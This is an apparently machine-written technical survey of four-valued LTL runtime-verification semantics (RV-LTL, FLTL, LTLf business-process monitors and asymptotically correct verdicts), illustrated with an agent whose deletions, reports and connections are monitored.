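| {} | No request has come | ⊤p |
| {r} | The request has no acknowledgement | ⊥p |
| {r} {} | The request still has no acknowledgement | ⊥p |
| {r} {a} | The second state acknowledges the request | ⊤p |
| {r} {a} {r} | The new request has no acknowledgement | ⊥p |

In general, the verdict is ⊥p if some request has no acknowledgement at or after it, and ⊤p otherwise. It is never ⊤ or ⊥, because every prefix is undecided. The derivation also covers prefixes that end in neither r nor a, which the paper's informal description leaves open. Such a prefix gets ⊥p if a request is waiting and ⊤p if none is.

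### The agent's run under RV-LTL

The four requirements on the database agent get these verdicts.

| After step | P1: no deletion before approval | P2: eventually a report | P3: every open has a later close | P4: from some point on the tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ⊤p | ⊥p | ⊥p | ⊥p |
| 1 | ⊤ | ⊥p | ⊥p | ⊤p |
| 2 | ⊤ | ⊥p | ⊥p | ⊥p |
| 3 | ⊤ | ⊥p | ⊤p | ⊤p |
| 4 | ⊤ | ⊥p | ⊥p | ⊥p |
| 5 | ⊤ | ⊤ | ⊥p | ⊤p |

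For P1, the verdict now changes at step 1, when the approval settles whether the property holds. FLTL output "true" both before and after that step. For P2, the monitor no longer outputs five false verdicts that it later withdraws. For P3, it distinguishes step 3, when the agent has closed its connection, from step 4, when it has opened another. The gain for P4 is smaller because the verdict repeats the latest test result, so it depends entirely on which step someone checks.

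The definition of "presumably false" does not estimate what will happen, although the words suggest a forecast and the 2008 report says that the system "will presumably violate the property". P3 gets ⊥p after step 0 because the agent has just opened a connection, which is poor evidence that it will never close it. Amjad and colleagues more accurately read a presumptive verdict as applying only if execution stops at that point. A monitor can output presumptive verdicts for ever without their indicating the right answer.

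A presumptive verdict does not indicate which definitive verdict is more likely to follow. Under the C++ requirement ¬spawn U init, no thread may start before initialisation is complete. The verdict is ⊥p throughout a correct start-up, and the next step can change it to ⊤ if initialisation finishes or to ⊥ if a thread starts too early. P1 has the verdict ⊤p after step 0, but a deletion without approval at step 1 would have changed it to ⊥.

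Presumptive verdicts do not always add information to LTL3. According to Amjad and colleagues, an undecided safety property can only get ⊤p and an undecided guarantee property only ⊥p, so a user can read ? as ⊤p for a safety property and ⊥p for a guarantee property. P1 and P2 follow this pattern, but formulas with "next" can break it. X pass and X̄ pass express the same property on infinite traces, which is both a safety and a guarantee property. After one state, X pass gets ⊥p and X̄ pass gets ⊤p.

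The benefit is clearer for obligation properties that mix the two classes. An LTL3 monitor for G ¬del ∨ F report may output ? forever. An RV-LTL monitor outputs ⊤p until the first deletion, then ⊥p until a report. If the report never comes, the verdict stays at ⊥p, and the run does violate the formula. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, make the same point with ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p, which gets ⊤p throughout an endless run of p and ⊥p throughout an endless run of q.

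### Building the monitor

Bauer and colleagues turn the definition directly into a machine by building one Moore machine for LTL3 and another for FLTL, running both on the same input, and combining their outputs.

The LTL3 machine is built from the Büchi automata for φ and ¬φ. The FLTL machine is built from a nondeterministic automaton that accepts exactly the finite traces on which φ is true in FLTL. Making this automaton deterministic gives the FLTL machine, which outputs ⊤ in accepting states and ⊥ in all others.

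Each state of the combined machine is a pair (q, q′), with q from the LTL3 machine and q′ from the FLTL machine. Each input updates both parts. If the output at q is ⊤ or ⊥, the combined machine outputs the same verdict. If it is ?, the combined machine outputs ⊤p or ⊥p, depending on the output at q′.

For P3, the LTL3 machine has a single state, which always outputs ?. The FLTL machine needs two states, "nothing owed", which outputs ⊤, and "close owed", which outputs ⊥. Their product, the combined machine, therefore has two states. Of the six propositions, only open and close affect it.

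| Current state | Output | Input contains close | Input contains open but not close | Input contains neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing owed | ⊤p | Nothing owed | Close owed | Nothing owed |
| Close owed | ⊥p | Nothing owed | Close owed | Close owed |

The machine starts in "nothing owed". In the agent's run, the open at step 0 moves it to "close owed", where it stays through step 2. The close at step 3 moves it back to "nothing owed", and the open at step 4 returns it to "close owed", where it stays at step 5. Its outputs for steps 0 to 5 are ⊥p, ⊥p, ⊥p, ⊤p, ⊥p and ⊥p, as in the table for the whole run. A state that contains both open and close leads to "nothing owed", because F close includes the present step.

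For P1, the LTL3 and FLTL machines each have three states: "neither approval nor deletion yet", "approved in time" and "deleted without approval". In these states, the LTL3 machine outputs ?, ⊤ and ⊥, and the FLTL machine outputs ⊤, ⊤ and ⊥. The two machines are always in matching states, so the combined machine can reach only three of the nine possible pairs, where it outputs ⊤p, ⊤ and ⊥.

In the worst case, the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The first exponential comes from translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (Leucker, 2025) describes a translation that begins with an alternating automaton, which can require several next states at once. Converting it to a nondeterministic automaton can make it exponentially larger. The second comes from making the nondeterministic automaton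 deterministic. The deterministic automaton has to keep track of every state the nondeterministic one could be in, and a set of m states has 2^m subsets.

A formula of length n can thus lead to about 2^(2^n) states, which is over four billion for n = 5. Pairing two machines of this size squares the number to 2^(2^(n+1)), which is still doubly exponential. Standard algorithms can shrink the monitor to the smallest equivalent machine, but the 2008 report uses work by Kupferman and Vardi to show that even the smallest machine for some formulas needs a doubly exponential number of states.

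According to Bauer and colleagues, methods that appear to do better either handle only part of LTL, use a variant in which some requirements need much longer formulas, or give up the single deterministic machine and do more work at each step.

Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, tested a monitor that does more work at each step, using a version of the four verdicts for finite runs. The monitor applies formula progression twice per step, once as if the trace ended there and once as if it continued. The first result shows whether the trace currently satisfies the formula. A satisfiability check on the second shows whether later states can change that. For example, after step 0 of the agent's run, P3 is false if the trace ends. If the trace continues, F close ∧ G(open → F close) remains,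 which later states can satisfy, so the violation is provisional.

This method doesn't build a machine in advance and explores only the run that occurs. In the experiments without arithmetic constraints, it handled 18% more benchmarks than the automata-based monitor, which ran out of time on large formulas. Where both succeeded, the automata-based monitor was about twice as fast. Running the two in parallel handled about 30% more benchmarks than automata alone. The doubly exponential bound is therefore a practical limit for large formulas, such as the long conjunctions of rules that companies use to monitor business processes, but it hardly matters for formulas like P1 to P4.

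### What the authors gave up

Bauer and colleagues list three drawbacks in the 2008 report. The most basic is that RV-LTL, like LTL3, has no rule for deriving a formula's verdict from the verdicts on its parts. For example, after the agent's first state, X ok, X ¬ok and X pass all get ⊥p, but X ok ∨ X ¬ok gets ⊤ while X ok ∨ X pass gets ⊥p.

The report is not quite consistent about disjunction. It lists, as a basic rule shared by all the compared logics, that the verdict on "φ or ψ" is the join of the verdicts on φ and ψ, but LTL3 and RV-LTL both break this rule. An engineer who monitors φ and ψ separately and joins the verdicts may get a result that is too low for φ ∨ ψ, but never one that is too high.

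Giving up anticipation would restore such rules. *LTL semantics for Runtime Verification*, a set of slides by Leucker based on the 2010 article, also presents a four-valued logic named FLTL4. At the last state, it gives ⊥p to every formula X φ and ⊤p to every formula X̄ φ, and it computes the value of every other formula from the values of its parts. It gives ⊥p to X ok ∨ X ¬ok after one state, although the formula cannot fail. If p never occurs, it also keeps giving ⊥p to the contradiction F p ∧ G ¬p, just as PSL's level for that formula stays "pending".

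Another approach is to compute more than a verdict for each subformula. Amjad and colleagues conjectured in 2024, and again in 2026, that four sets of traces per formula would give RV-LTL an inductive definition, as two sets do for LTL3. Since FLTL already has an inductive definition, one can compute the FLTL value and the two LTL3 sets for every subformula, then apply RV-LTL's four cases at the end. The result is inductive, but it still layers RV-LTL on FLTL and LTL3, as the original definition does.

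The second drawback is that RV-LTL has no verdict on the empty trace, except for formulas that are true of every infinite trace or of none. FLTL needs a last state, and the empty trace has none. A Moore machine must still output something in its starting state, so the 2008 construction uses ⊤p as a placeholder. The monitor for P2 starts at ⊤p and drops to ⊥p after the first state without a report. The monitor for ¬P2 also starts at ⊤p, although on any other trace a formula and its negation must get opposite verdicts. The 2007 workshop abstract avoided the problem by using Mealy machines, which output only on transitions and so output nothing before the first step.

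Some LTL equivalences fail in RV-LTL because they fail in FLTL, such as the one between ¬X pass and X ¬pass. Equivalences that also hold in FLTL, such as the unwinding rules, still hold in RV-LTL, but others can produce opposite presumptive verdicts. For example, G ¬del and G(¬del ∧ X true) are equivalent in LTL, because the second only adds that every step has a successor. After any prefix in which the agent deletes nothing, G ¬del gets ⊤p but the longer formula gets ⊥p, because X true is false at the last state in FLTL.

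A tool that simplifies formulas by the rules of LTL before building an RV-LTL monitor can therefore change the presumptive verdicts, but never the definitive ones, which come from LTL3.

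## Four verdicts in monitoring tools and for processes that end, 2008 to 2015

Like Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, other groups divided the undecided prefixes in two. They called the provisional verdicts "currently", "still", "weakly" or "temporarily" true and false. Despite their similar names, the verdicts can differ on the same prefix, because each group chose how to evaluate the run so far and which continuations to check before making a verdict definitive. RV-LTL evaluates the run so far using FLTL and checks only infinite continuations. Researchers who monitor business processes evaluate the run so far in the same way, but they check finite continuations, including the one in which the process stops now.

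### "Currently", "still" and "weak"

Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011), in *What can you verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, used the verdicts "true", "false", "currently true" and "currently false". *Runtime Enforcement for Component-Based Systems* (2014) uses the same four verdicts for monitors that intervene to keep a system within its requirements. In the 2014 paper, a property is a set of finite traces, and a safety property contains every prefix of each of its traces. Once a trace is outside a safety property, all its extensions are outside too. The verdict is then immediately "false", so a monitor never needs "currently false" for a safety property.

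The formula X pass is an exception to this pattern in RV-LTL, but not here. A one-state trace satisfies X̄ pass but not X pass, so the two formulas describe different sets of finite traces, and only X̄ pass is a safety property.

RuleR, which Howard Barringer, David Rydeheard and Klaus Havelund described in 2008, monitors a run with rules that activate other rules from step to step. Its provisional verdicts are "still true" and "still false". An engineer can mark some rules as forbidden at the end of the trace, and the requirement fails if one of them is still active then. The *RuleRunner technical report* (2013) describes a related system in which "eventually φ" stays undecided until φ occurs and becomes false if the trace ends first. RuleRunner applies the FLTL convention once, at the real end of the trace, whereas RV-LTL applies it after every step.

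MarQ, a tool from 2015, monitors properties written as quantified event automata, which are finite automata with quantified variables, as in "for every file f". Its verdicts of strong success and strong failure are final, but further events can change weak success and weak failure.

"Currently" has another meaning in *Accelerated Runtime Verification of LTL Specifications with Counting Semantics*, where Ramy Medhat and colleagues run four-valued monitors on graphics processors. They check requirements that involve counting objects, such as "a process must close at least half of the files it has opened". The system monitors each file separately and then counts the results. "Currently true" means that enough files have definitively met the requirement to reach the threshold, although files opened later could lower the share. "Presumably true" means that the count depends on files whose own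 verdicts are provisional. The monitor ran on average 7 times as fast on the graphics processor as on a single processor core, and 1.75 times as fast as on a multi-core processor.

### Repeating the last state

Morse, Cordeiro and colleagues (2013), in *Model checking LTL properties over ANSI-C programs with bounded traces*, adapted the four verdicts to C programs. They judge an undecided prefix by repeating its last state forever and evaluating the formula on the resulting infinite trace. The verdict is ⊤p if the formula is true on that trace and ⊥p if not. Equivalent LTL formulas therefore always get the same verdict, unlike in RV-LTL. For example, G ¬del and G(¬del ∧ X true) both get ⊤p after the agent's first state.

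For formulas without "next", the method always gives the same verdicts as RV-LTL. If the last observed state repeats forever, an "until" that is still unfulfilled in that state is never fulfilled, so it is false, as it is in FLTL. With "next", the verdicts can differ. For a run with the single state {pass}, RV-LTL gives X pass the verdict ⊥p because there is no second state, while the method gives ⊤p because the state repeats.

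Repeating the last state forever suits a C program that has finished, because its variables keep their values. It suits events less well, because if the agent's last state were {report, pass}, the agent would file a report at every later step.

Morse and colleagues built their method into ESBMC, a model checker that explores a program's possible runs but limits how many times each loop repeats. The tool reports the lowest verdict over all the runs it explores. One test used a counter i that increased by one forever, and required that whenever i was even, it was divisible by 3 then or later. As the limit rose from 1 to 6, the verdicts were ⊤p, ⊥p, ⊤p, ⊥p, ⊥p and ⊤p, and limits 7 to 12 gave the same sequence. Morse and colleagues suggest that regular returns to ⊤p are typical of a program that meets a request-and-response requirement.

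Their own examples show how fragile this sign is. Three small programs alternate a variable s between 0 and 1 forever, with 0 as the request and 1 as the response. All three have the same infinite trace, which meets the requirement. But when ESBMC cuts the loops short, one program always ends at 0, another always ends at 1, and the third ends at either value depending on the limit. The verdicts differ only because the loops are arranged differently.

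The sign does not help with "toggle" requirements such as G((p → F ¬p) ∧ (¬p → F p)), which require p to keep changing. Repeating any state forever stops the changes, so the verdict is ⊥p after every prefix. When p was "i is odd", the verdict was ⊥p at all twelve limits, although i alternates between odd and even.

### Verdicts for business processes

In 2011, Fabrizio Maggi, Marco Montali and colleagues built four-valued monitors for processes that normally end, such as a ticket booking or a purchase order. The monitors checked constraints written in DECLARE, a language that describes a process by the rules it must obey. Staff may carry out the tasks in any order that breaks no rule.

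In *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2014) gave this method a formal basis in LTLf. They note that RV-LTL monitors assume infinite continuations, while business processes have finite ones. Their definitions use finite traces throughout.

| Verdict | If the process stopped now | If it continued for any finite number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | Constraint met | Always met |
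| Temporarily satisfied | Constraint met | Some continuation violates it |
| Temporarily violated | Constraint not met | Some continuation meets it |
| Permanently violated | Constraint not met | Never met |

Stopping now counts as a continuation of zero steps, so a constraint that the current trace violates cannot be permanently satisfied, whatever happens later. RV-LTL has no such rule. After one state, it gives X true the verdict ⊤, even though there is no next state yet.

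These monitors can also make temporary verdicts permanent when the process ends, because no continuations remain. A temporarily satisfied constraint then counts as satisfied, and a temporarily violated one as violated. An RV-LTL monitor has no such final step, because its definition assumes that the run never ends.

De Giacomo and colleagues list the possible verdicts for eleven common DECLARE constraints, none of which can get all four. "Existence", which requires a task to happen at some time, starts as temporarily violated and can become permanently satisfied, like P2. "Precedence", which allows one task only after another, can get every verdict except temporarily violated, like P1. "Response", which requires one task to follow another, can get only the two temporary verdicts, like P3.

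### One automaton for all four verdicts

A monitor for finite processes does not need the LTL3 half of an RV-LTL monitor. It needs only the automaton that accepts exactly the finite traces on which the formula is true. Maggi, Montali and colleagues gave each of its states one of four colours, depending on whether the state is accepting and which states the automaton can reach from it:

- An accepting state from which it can reach only accepting states means "permanently satisfied".
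- An accepting state from which it can reach some rejecting state means "temporarily satisfied".
- A rejecting state from which it can reach some accepting state means "temporarily violated".
- A rejecting state from which it can reach only rejecting states means "permanently violated".

This works because a deterministic automaton is in exactly one state after any prefix. If the process stopped now, the formula would hold exactly when that state is accepting. Each finite continuation leads from that state to one that gives the result for the longer trace, so the reachable states cover every way the process could continue and then end.

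A tool can colour the whole automaton with two backward searches. One search starts from the accepting states and finds every state that can reach one. The other does the same for the rejecting states.

*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the method with a formula that uses all four colours. A similar formula for the agent could be X(del → X̄ report). It requires a second step. If the agent deletes data at that step and there is a third step, the agent must report at the third.

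| What the automaton has read | Type of state | States it can still reach | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second step yet | Rejecting | Both types | Temporarily violated |
| A deletion at the second step and nothing after it | Accepting | Both types | Temporarily satisfied |
| No deletion at the second step, or a deletion and then a report | Accepting | Accepting only | Permanently satisfied |
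| A deletion at the second step and no report at the third | Rejecting | Rejecting only | Permanently violated |

The formula is false before the second step, because the strong next requires that step to exist. It is true after a deletion at the second step, because the weak next requires a report only if there is a third step.

De Giacomo and colleagues justified the colours by writing a separate formula for each verdict. They used LDLf, which extends LTLf with regular expressions and can describe any finite automaton. The automata for the four formulas have the same states and transitions and differ only in which states accept. Exactly one of them accepts after each prefix, so a single automaton with four colours can replace them.

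The 2020 article contains a misprint in the rule for "temporarily violated", which requires both that the automaton cannot reach an accepting state and that it can. Only the second condition fits the definition. A tool should make the automaton deterministic before colouring it, because a nondeterministic automaton could be in both an accepting and a rejecting state after the same prefix, and the two states would have different colours.

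For P3, the states "nothing owed" and "close owed" can each reach the other, so both verdicts are temporary. P1 needs only its three-state FLTL machine. On the agent's six steps, the coloured automata give the same verdicts as RV-LTL for all four requirements. The labels use "temporarily" in place of "presumably", and "permanently" for the definitive verdicts. The method avoids Büchi automata, but its worst case is still doubly exponential.

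### Constraints in conflict

Giving each constraint one of four verdicts is not enough to show whether a process can still meet all its constraints together. In an example by De Giacomo and colleagues, a customer books a ticket. The customer may pay at most once, must collect the ticket after paying, and may collect it only after paying. A customer who pays must also accept the regulations, before or after the payment. The customer may not both collect the ticket and cancel the booking. The customer pays, accepts the regulations and then cancels.

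| Constraint | At the start | After paying | After accepting | After cancelling | When the process ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one payment | Temp. satisfied | Temp. satisfied | Temp. satisfied | Temp. satisfied | Perm. satisfied |
| Ticket after payment | Temp. satisfied | Temp. violated | Temp. violated | Temp. violated | Perm. violated |
| No ticket before payment | Temp. satisfied | Perm. satisfied | Perm. satisfied | Perm. satisfied | Perm. satisfied |
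| Regulations accepted | Temp. satisfied | Temp. violated | Perm. satisfied | Perm. satisfied | Perm. satisfied |
| Not both ticket and cancellation | Temp. satisfied | Temp. satisfied | Temp. satisfied | Temp. satisfied | Perm. satisfied |
| All five together | Temp. satisfied | Temp. violated | Temp. violated | Perm. violated | Perm. violated |

The cancellation changes none of the five separate verdicts. The customer could still meet the second constraint by collecting the ticket, or keep the last one by not collecting it. No continuation does both, so the automaton for all five constraints together reports a permanent violation as soon as the customer cancels. Taking the lowest of the separate verdicts would give only "temporarily violated", and the violation would become definitive only when the process ended. An RV-LTL monitor for the conjunction as one formula also detects the conflict,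 since no infinite continuation meets all five constraints either.

The joint monitor can also warn staff before they make a mistake by listing the tasks that would immediately cause a permanent violation. At the start, the list contains collecting the ticket, and after the payment it contains paying a second time.

Because LDLf can express verdicts as formulas, one constraint can depend on the verdict of another. De Giacomo and colleagues call such a dependent constraint a metaconstraint. One metaconstraint requires the customer to return the ticket if the booking includes both a collected ticket and a cancellation. If the customer in the example collects the ticket after all, the last constraint becomes permanently violated, and the duty to return the ticket becomes temporarily violated. Returning the ticket permanently satisfies that duty. A metaconstraint of this kind needs a definitive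 verdict as its trigger, because later events might still undo a temporary violation.

### Where finite and infinite continuations disagree

RV-LTL and the monitors for finite processes give matching verdicts for P1 to P4, but not for other formulas. Three examples show the different ways the verdicts can conflict, with each LTLf verdict taken after at least one state.

| Formula | Plain reading | RV-LTL | Four-valued LTLf |
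|---|---|---|---|
| F(report ∧ ¬X true) | The last action is a report | ⊥ | Temporarily satisfied if the latest state contains a report, otherwise temporarily violated |
| G X true | There is always a next step | ⊤ | Permanently violated |
| GF pass ∧ GF ¬pass | The tests pass again and again and fail again and again | ⊥p | Permanently violated |

In the first formula, ¬X true holds only at a state with no successor. An infinite trace has no such state, so no infinite trace satisfies the formula. RV-LTL therefore gives ⊥ before the agent does anything, even though the requirement makes sense for an agent that should finish by reporting. A finite trace satisfies the formula exactly when its last state contains a report. On the agent's run, LTLf gives "temporarily violated" after steps 0 to 4 and "temporarily satisfied" after step 5. A seventh step without a report would change the verdict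 back to "temporarily violated".

For G X true, RV-LTL and the finite-trace semantics of De Giacomo and colleagues give contradictory definitive verdicts after the first step. RV-LTL gives ⊤ because every state of an infinite trace has a successor. Under the finite-trace semantics, the formula is permanently violated because, whenever the process ends, its last state will have no successor. Before the first step, the formula is temporarily satisfied because De Giacomo and colleagues allow the empty trace, where "always" holds because there are no states to check.

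The third formula is equivalent to Morse and colleagues' toggle requirement. The agent's tests have alternated so far. The run would satisfy the formula if they kept alternating forever, and violate it if they passed forever from some point on, so every prefix is undecided and RV-LTL must give a presumptive verdict, which it takes from FLTL. In FLTL, F pass is true at the last observed state only if the tests pass there, and F ¬pass is true only if they fail there. They cannot both hold, so the verdict is ⊥p after every prefix. For the same reason, no non-empty finite trace satisfies the formula, so it is permanently violated under LTLf.

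The same effect erases the difference between recurrence (GF φ) and persistence (FG φ). *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* notes that the two formulas are equivalent on finite traces, because both mean that φ holds at the last state. Four-valued LTLf and RV-LTL therefore give "the tests pass again and again" and "from some point on the tests always pass" the same verdict after every prefix. An infinite run in which the agent's tests alternated between passing and failing would satisfy only the first requirement.

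For formulas without "next", RV-LTL and LTLf can disagree only as they do on the third formula. If a finite continuation satisfies such a formula, repeating its last state for ever gives an infinite continuation that also satisfies it, for the reason that made Morse and colleagues' verdicts match RV-LTL's. So if no infinite continuation satisfies the formula, no finite one does either, and whenever RV-LTL gives ⊥, LTLf gives "permanently violated". The same argument applied to the formula's negation shows that whenever RV-LTL gives ⊤, LTLf gives "permanently satisfied". The converse fails, because LTLf can give a permanent verdict on a formula that RV-LTL leaves open.

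The choice between the two sets of verdicts depends on whether the system is meant to stop. If every booking ends, a constraint that no finite trace can meet is violated from the start, and staff should know. A server designed to run forever can meet a requirement to keep switching between two backup machines by never stopping, so "permanently violated" would be the wrong verdict.

### Formulas on which both readings agree

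In the same work, Alessandro Artale, Andrea Mazzullo and Ana Ozaki identify two groups of formulas for which the distinction between finite and infinite traces matters much less. Formulas in both groups are built from propositions, negated propositions, "and" and "or". The first group also allows "until", and therefore "eventually", while the second allows "release", and therefore "always". The formula φ R ψ, "φ releases ψ", requires ψ to hold up to and including the first step at which φ holds, or for ever if φ never does.

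Their results, restricted here to LTL, link each finite trace to its infinite continuations and each infinite trace to its prefixes.

| Group | A finite trace satisfies the formula exactly when | An infinite trace satisfies the formula exactly when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "until" | All its infinite continuations do | At least one of its prefixes does | P2, F report |
| With "release" | At least one infinite continuation does | All its prefixes do | P1, written as ok R (¬del ∨ ok) |

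RV-LTL and four-valued LTLf therefore give matching verdicts on every formula in either group. For example, if an infinite continuation contains a report, some finite prefix of it does too, and that prefix satisfies F report. Conversely, a finite continuation that contains a report satisfies the formula however it is extended. So a satisfying infinite continuation exists exactly when a satisfying finite one does. The same is true of violating continuations. For the formulas with "release", the same argument applies with satisfaction and violation swapped.

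The agreement extends to combinations of the two groups, such as G ¬del ∨ F report. Along any infinite trace, each part of the formula reaches its final truth value after finitely many steps and keeps it on all longer prefixes, so a long enough prefix satisfies the combination exactly when the infinite trace does.

P3 and P4 fall outside both groups because they nest "eventually" and "always", but they still get matching verdicts. Membership in either group guarantees matching verdicts but is not required for them. GF pass ∧ GF ¬pass uses the same nesting and gets conflicting verdicts, so an engineer has to check formulas with this nesting one at a time.

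Within either group, two formulas are equivalent on finite traces exactly when they are equivalent on infinite ones, so replacing a formula with an equivalent one from the same group cannot change its RV-LTL verdict, even a presumptive one. G(¬del ∧ X true) belongs to neither group because it contains the strong next. If the first group also admits the strong next, equivalence on finite traces still implies equivalence on infinite ones, but the reverse fails. For example, X true and pass ∨ ¬pass are equivalent only on infinite traces.

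Research on automated planning uses a different criterion, called insensitivity to infiniteness. A formula meets it if its truth value never changes when a finished trace is extended with infinitely many states in which a special "end" proposition is true and all others are false. P1, P2 and P3 meet it, because the added states contain no deletions or opens that could break a rule, and no approvals, reports or closes that could fulfil one. A planner can therefore check them with tools built for infinite traces. P4 does not meet it. If the tests pass at the last real step, P4 is true of the finite trace but false of the extended one, because pass is false in every added state.

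## Presumptive verdicts that never settle on the right answer, 2012

A wrong presumptive verdict does little harm if later verdicts correct it. Morgenstern, Gesell and Schneider (2012), in *An Asymptotically Correct Finite Path Semantics for LTL*, showed that RV-LTL's verdicts on an endless run may never settle on the right answer. They found a formula that stays "presumably true" throughout a run that violates it, and another that stays "presumably false" throughout a run that satisfies it. Their replacement verdicts avoid both errors, but no set of verdicts can settle correctly for every LTL formula, even if users don't need to know when the verdicts have settled.

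### Wrong at every step

Suppose two servers can take charge of a database. Let p1 mean that server 1 is in charge and p2 that server 2 is. The formula FG p1 ∨ FG p2 requires that, from some point on, the same server always be in charge. If the servers swap at every step, the run violates the formula.

Every prefix is undecided, because the servers may stop swapping at the next step or never stop. FLTL therefore determines the presumptive verdict. On a finite trace, FG p1 is true if p1 holds from some position through the last state. That position can be the last state, so FG p1 is true exactly when p1 holds in the last state.

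| After step | State | FG p1 | FG p2 | FG p1 ∨ FG p2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {p1} | ⊤p | ⊥p | ⊤p |
| 1 | {p2} | ⊥p | ⊤p | ⊤p |
| 2 | {p1} | ⊤p | ⊥p | ⊤p |
| 3 | {p2} | ⊥p | ⊤p | ⊤p |

One half of the formula is true at every step, but the true half alternates, and RV-LTL does not check whether it stays the same. The same problem occurs in the database agent's run, where FG pass ∨ FG ¬pass ("the test result eventually stops changing") gets ⊤p after each of the six steps, although the result changes at every step.

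The opposite error needs two kinds of request. Suppose an agent uses two databases. It opens a connection to the first with r1 and closes it with a1, and it does the same for the second with r2 and a2. The requirement is G(r1 → F a1) ∧ G(r2 → F a2). Whenever the agent closes one connection, it opens the other in the same step.

| After step | State | First database | Second database | Both together |
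|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {r1, a2} | ⊥p | ⊤p | ⊥p |
| 1 | {r2, a1} | ⊤p | ⊥p | ⊥p |
| 2 | {r1, a2} | ⊥p | ⊤p | ⊥p |
| 3 | {r2, a1} | ⊤p | ⊥p | ⊥p |

The agent closes every connection one step after opening it, so the infinite run satisfies the requirement. But one connection is open after every step, so the verdict on the whole requirement is always ⊥p.

Morgenstern and colleagues write that a bad verdict on a good run "may be acceptable", and treat the permanent ⊤p on a bad run as the more serious fault. In both examples, even the entire infinite sequence of verdicts does not determine whether the run satisfies the formula. A run in which server 1 is in charge from the first step and stays in charge also gets ⊤p at every step, but it satisfies the formula. An agent that opens one connection and never closes it also gets ⊥p at every step, but its run violates the requirement. An engineer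 can recover the lost information by displaying the verdicts on the two halves separately. The verdict on each server's formula then keeps returning to ⊥p, and the verdict on each database's formula keeps returning to ⊤p.

RV-LTL has a partial defence, because Bauer and colleagues' 2008 report describes "presumably true" as a prediction about what will happen "once the system has stabilised". Servers that swap for ever never stabilise, so the prediction does not apply to them. But the monitor's verdict does not show this, and the purpose of monitoring FG p1 ∨ FG p2 is to find out whether the system stabilises.

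### Verdicts that depend only on the last state

The error with the two servers arises because FLTL evaluates formulas without "next" on a prefix as if its last state repeated forever. Bauer and Haslum (2010) proved this in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, a paper on automated planning, and point out that FG p ∨ FG q is equivalent to FG(p ∨ q) on such traces. For the servers, FG(p1 ∨ p2) requires only that some server always be in charge from some point on, and the swapping run satisfies it. RV-LTL gives this formula and FG p1 ∨ FG p2 the same verdict after every prefix, so on the swapping run the verdict is right for one formula and wrong for the other.

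For the same reason, RV-LTL always gives GF p and FG p the same verdict. If the last state repeats forever, both formulas hold exactly when that state contains p. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a light that flashes on and off. The requirement that it be on infinitely often seems to hold, but RV-LTL gives the verdict "presumably false" whenever the observation ends while the light is off.

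This merger is less harmful than the errors with two servers or two databases, because a user who knows the formula can still interpret the sequence of verdicts. GF p holds exactly when ⊤p occurs infinitely often, and FG p holds exactly when ⊥p occurs only finitely often. The user can interpret the verdicts for P3 like those for GF p, and the verdicts for P4 like those for FG p.

### Equivalent formulas with opposite verdicts

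The "next" operator causes a separate problem. G X a and X G a are equivalent in LTL, since both require a at every step after the first. After the two-state trace {a}{a}, FLTL evaluates them as follows:

- G X a requires X a at both positions. At step 0, X a is true because step 1 contains a. At step 1 it is false because there is no next state. The formula is false, and RV-LTL gives ⊥p.
- X G a requires a second state from which a always holds. Step 1 is such a state, because a holds there and the trace ends. The formula is true, and RV-LTL gives ⊤p.

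G X a fails at the last position of every finite trace, so its verdict is never ⊤p. If a holds forever, the run satisfies the formula, but the verdict stays ⊥p. Morgenstern and colleagues object that "always" should count as true until the monitor detects a violation.

Switching to the weak next X̄ fixes this formula but can break others. G X̄ a correctly gets ⊤p as long as a holds from the second step on. F X̄ a is meant to require that a holds at some step after the first, but in FLTL it is true on every finite trace because X̄ a is true at the last state. If a never holds, the verdict stays ⊤p forever, although the run violates the formula.

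Under the rule from Amjad and colleagues, an undecided safety property can only get ⊤p and an undecided guarantee property can only get ⊥p. G X a and F X̄ a are also stronger counterexamples to this rule than X pass. G X a is a safety property, because any violation shows up at the first later step where a is false, yet its only presumptive verdict is ⊥p. F X̄ a is a guarantee property, yet its only presumptive verdict is ⊤p. X pass breaks the rule only until the second step settles the formula, whereas G X a can break it forever.

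The rule does hold for formulas without "next". Suppose such a formula expresses a safety property and is false in FLTL after some undecided prefix u. By Bauer and Haslum's result, the run that continues u by repeating its last state forever violates the formula. Since this is a safety property, u followed by some finite number of repetitions is already a bad prefix. But the truth of a formula without "next" does not depend on how many times in a row a state repeats, so u itself must be a bad prefix, which contradicts the assumption that u is undecided. Applying the argument to the formula's negation proves the rule for guarantee properties.

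### Different verdicts for different classes

Morgenstern and colleagues keep the definitive verdicts of LTL3 and replace the FLTL half of RV-LTL. They give each class of formula its own presumptive verdicts, and the class determines how a user should read them.

| Class | Presumptive verdicts | An infinite run satisfies the formula when |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | ⊤G | The verdict never becomes ⊥ |
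| Guarantee | ⊥F | The verdict becomes ⊤ |
| Persistence | ⊤FG, ⊥FG | Only finitely many verdicts are ⊥FG or ⊥ |
| Recurrence | ⊤GF, ⊥GF | Infinitely many verdicts are ⊤GF or ⊤ |

They also drop the distinction between X and X̄. Their single "next" operator is weak in safety formulas and strong in guarantee formulas, so the verdict for G X a is ⊤G until a violation occurs.

The main change is a stricter rule for "or" in persistence formulas, because new names alone would still leave the verdict for the two servers positive at every step. The breakpoint is the latest step at which the disjunction got a negative verdict, or the start of the run if there has been none. The disjunction gets ⊤FG only if one of its halves has had a positive verdict at every step since the breakpoint. A monitor can do this by keeping a list of the halves that still qualify. When the list becomes empty, the monitor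 outputs ⊥FG and starts again with both halves.

| After step | State | FG p1 | FG p2 | Halves that still qualify | FG p1 ∨ FG p2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {p1} | ⊤FG | ⊥FG | FG p1 | ⊤FG |
| 1 | {p2} | ⊥FG | ⊤FG | None | ⊥FG |
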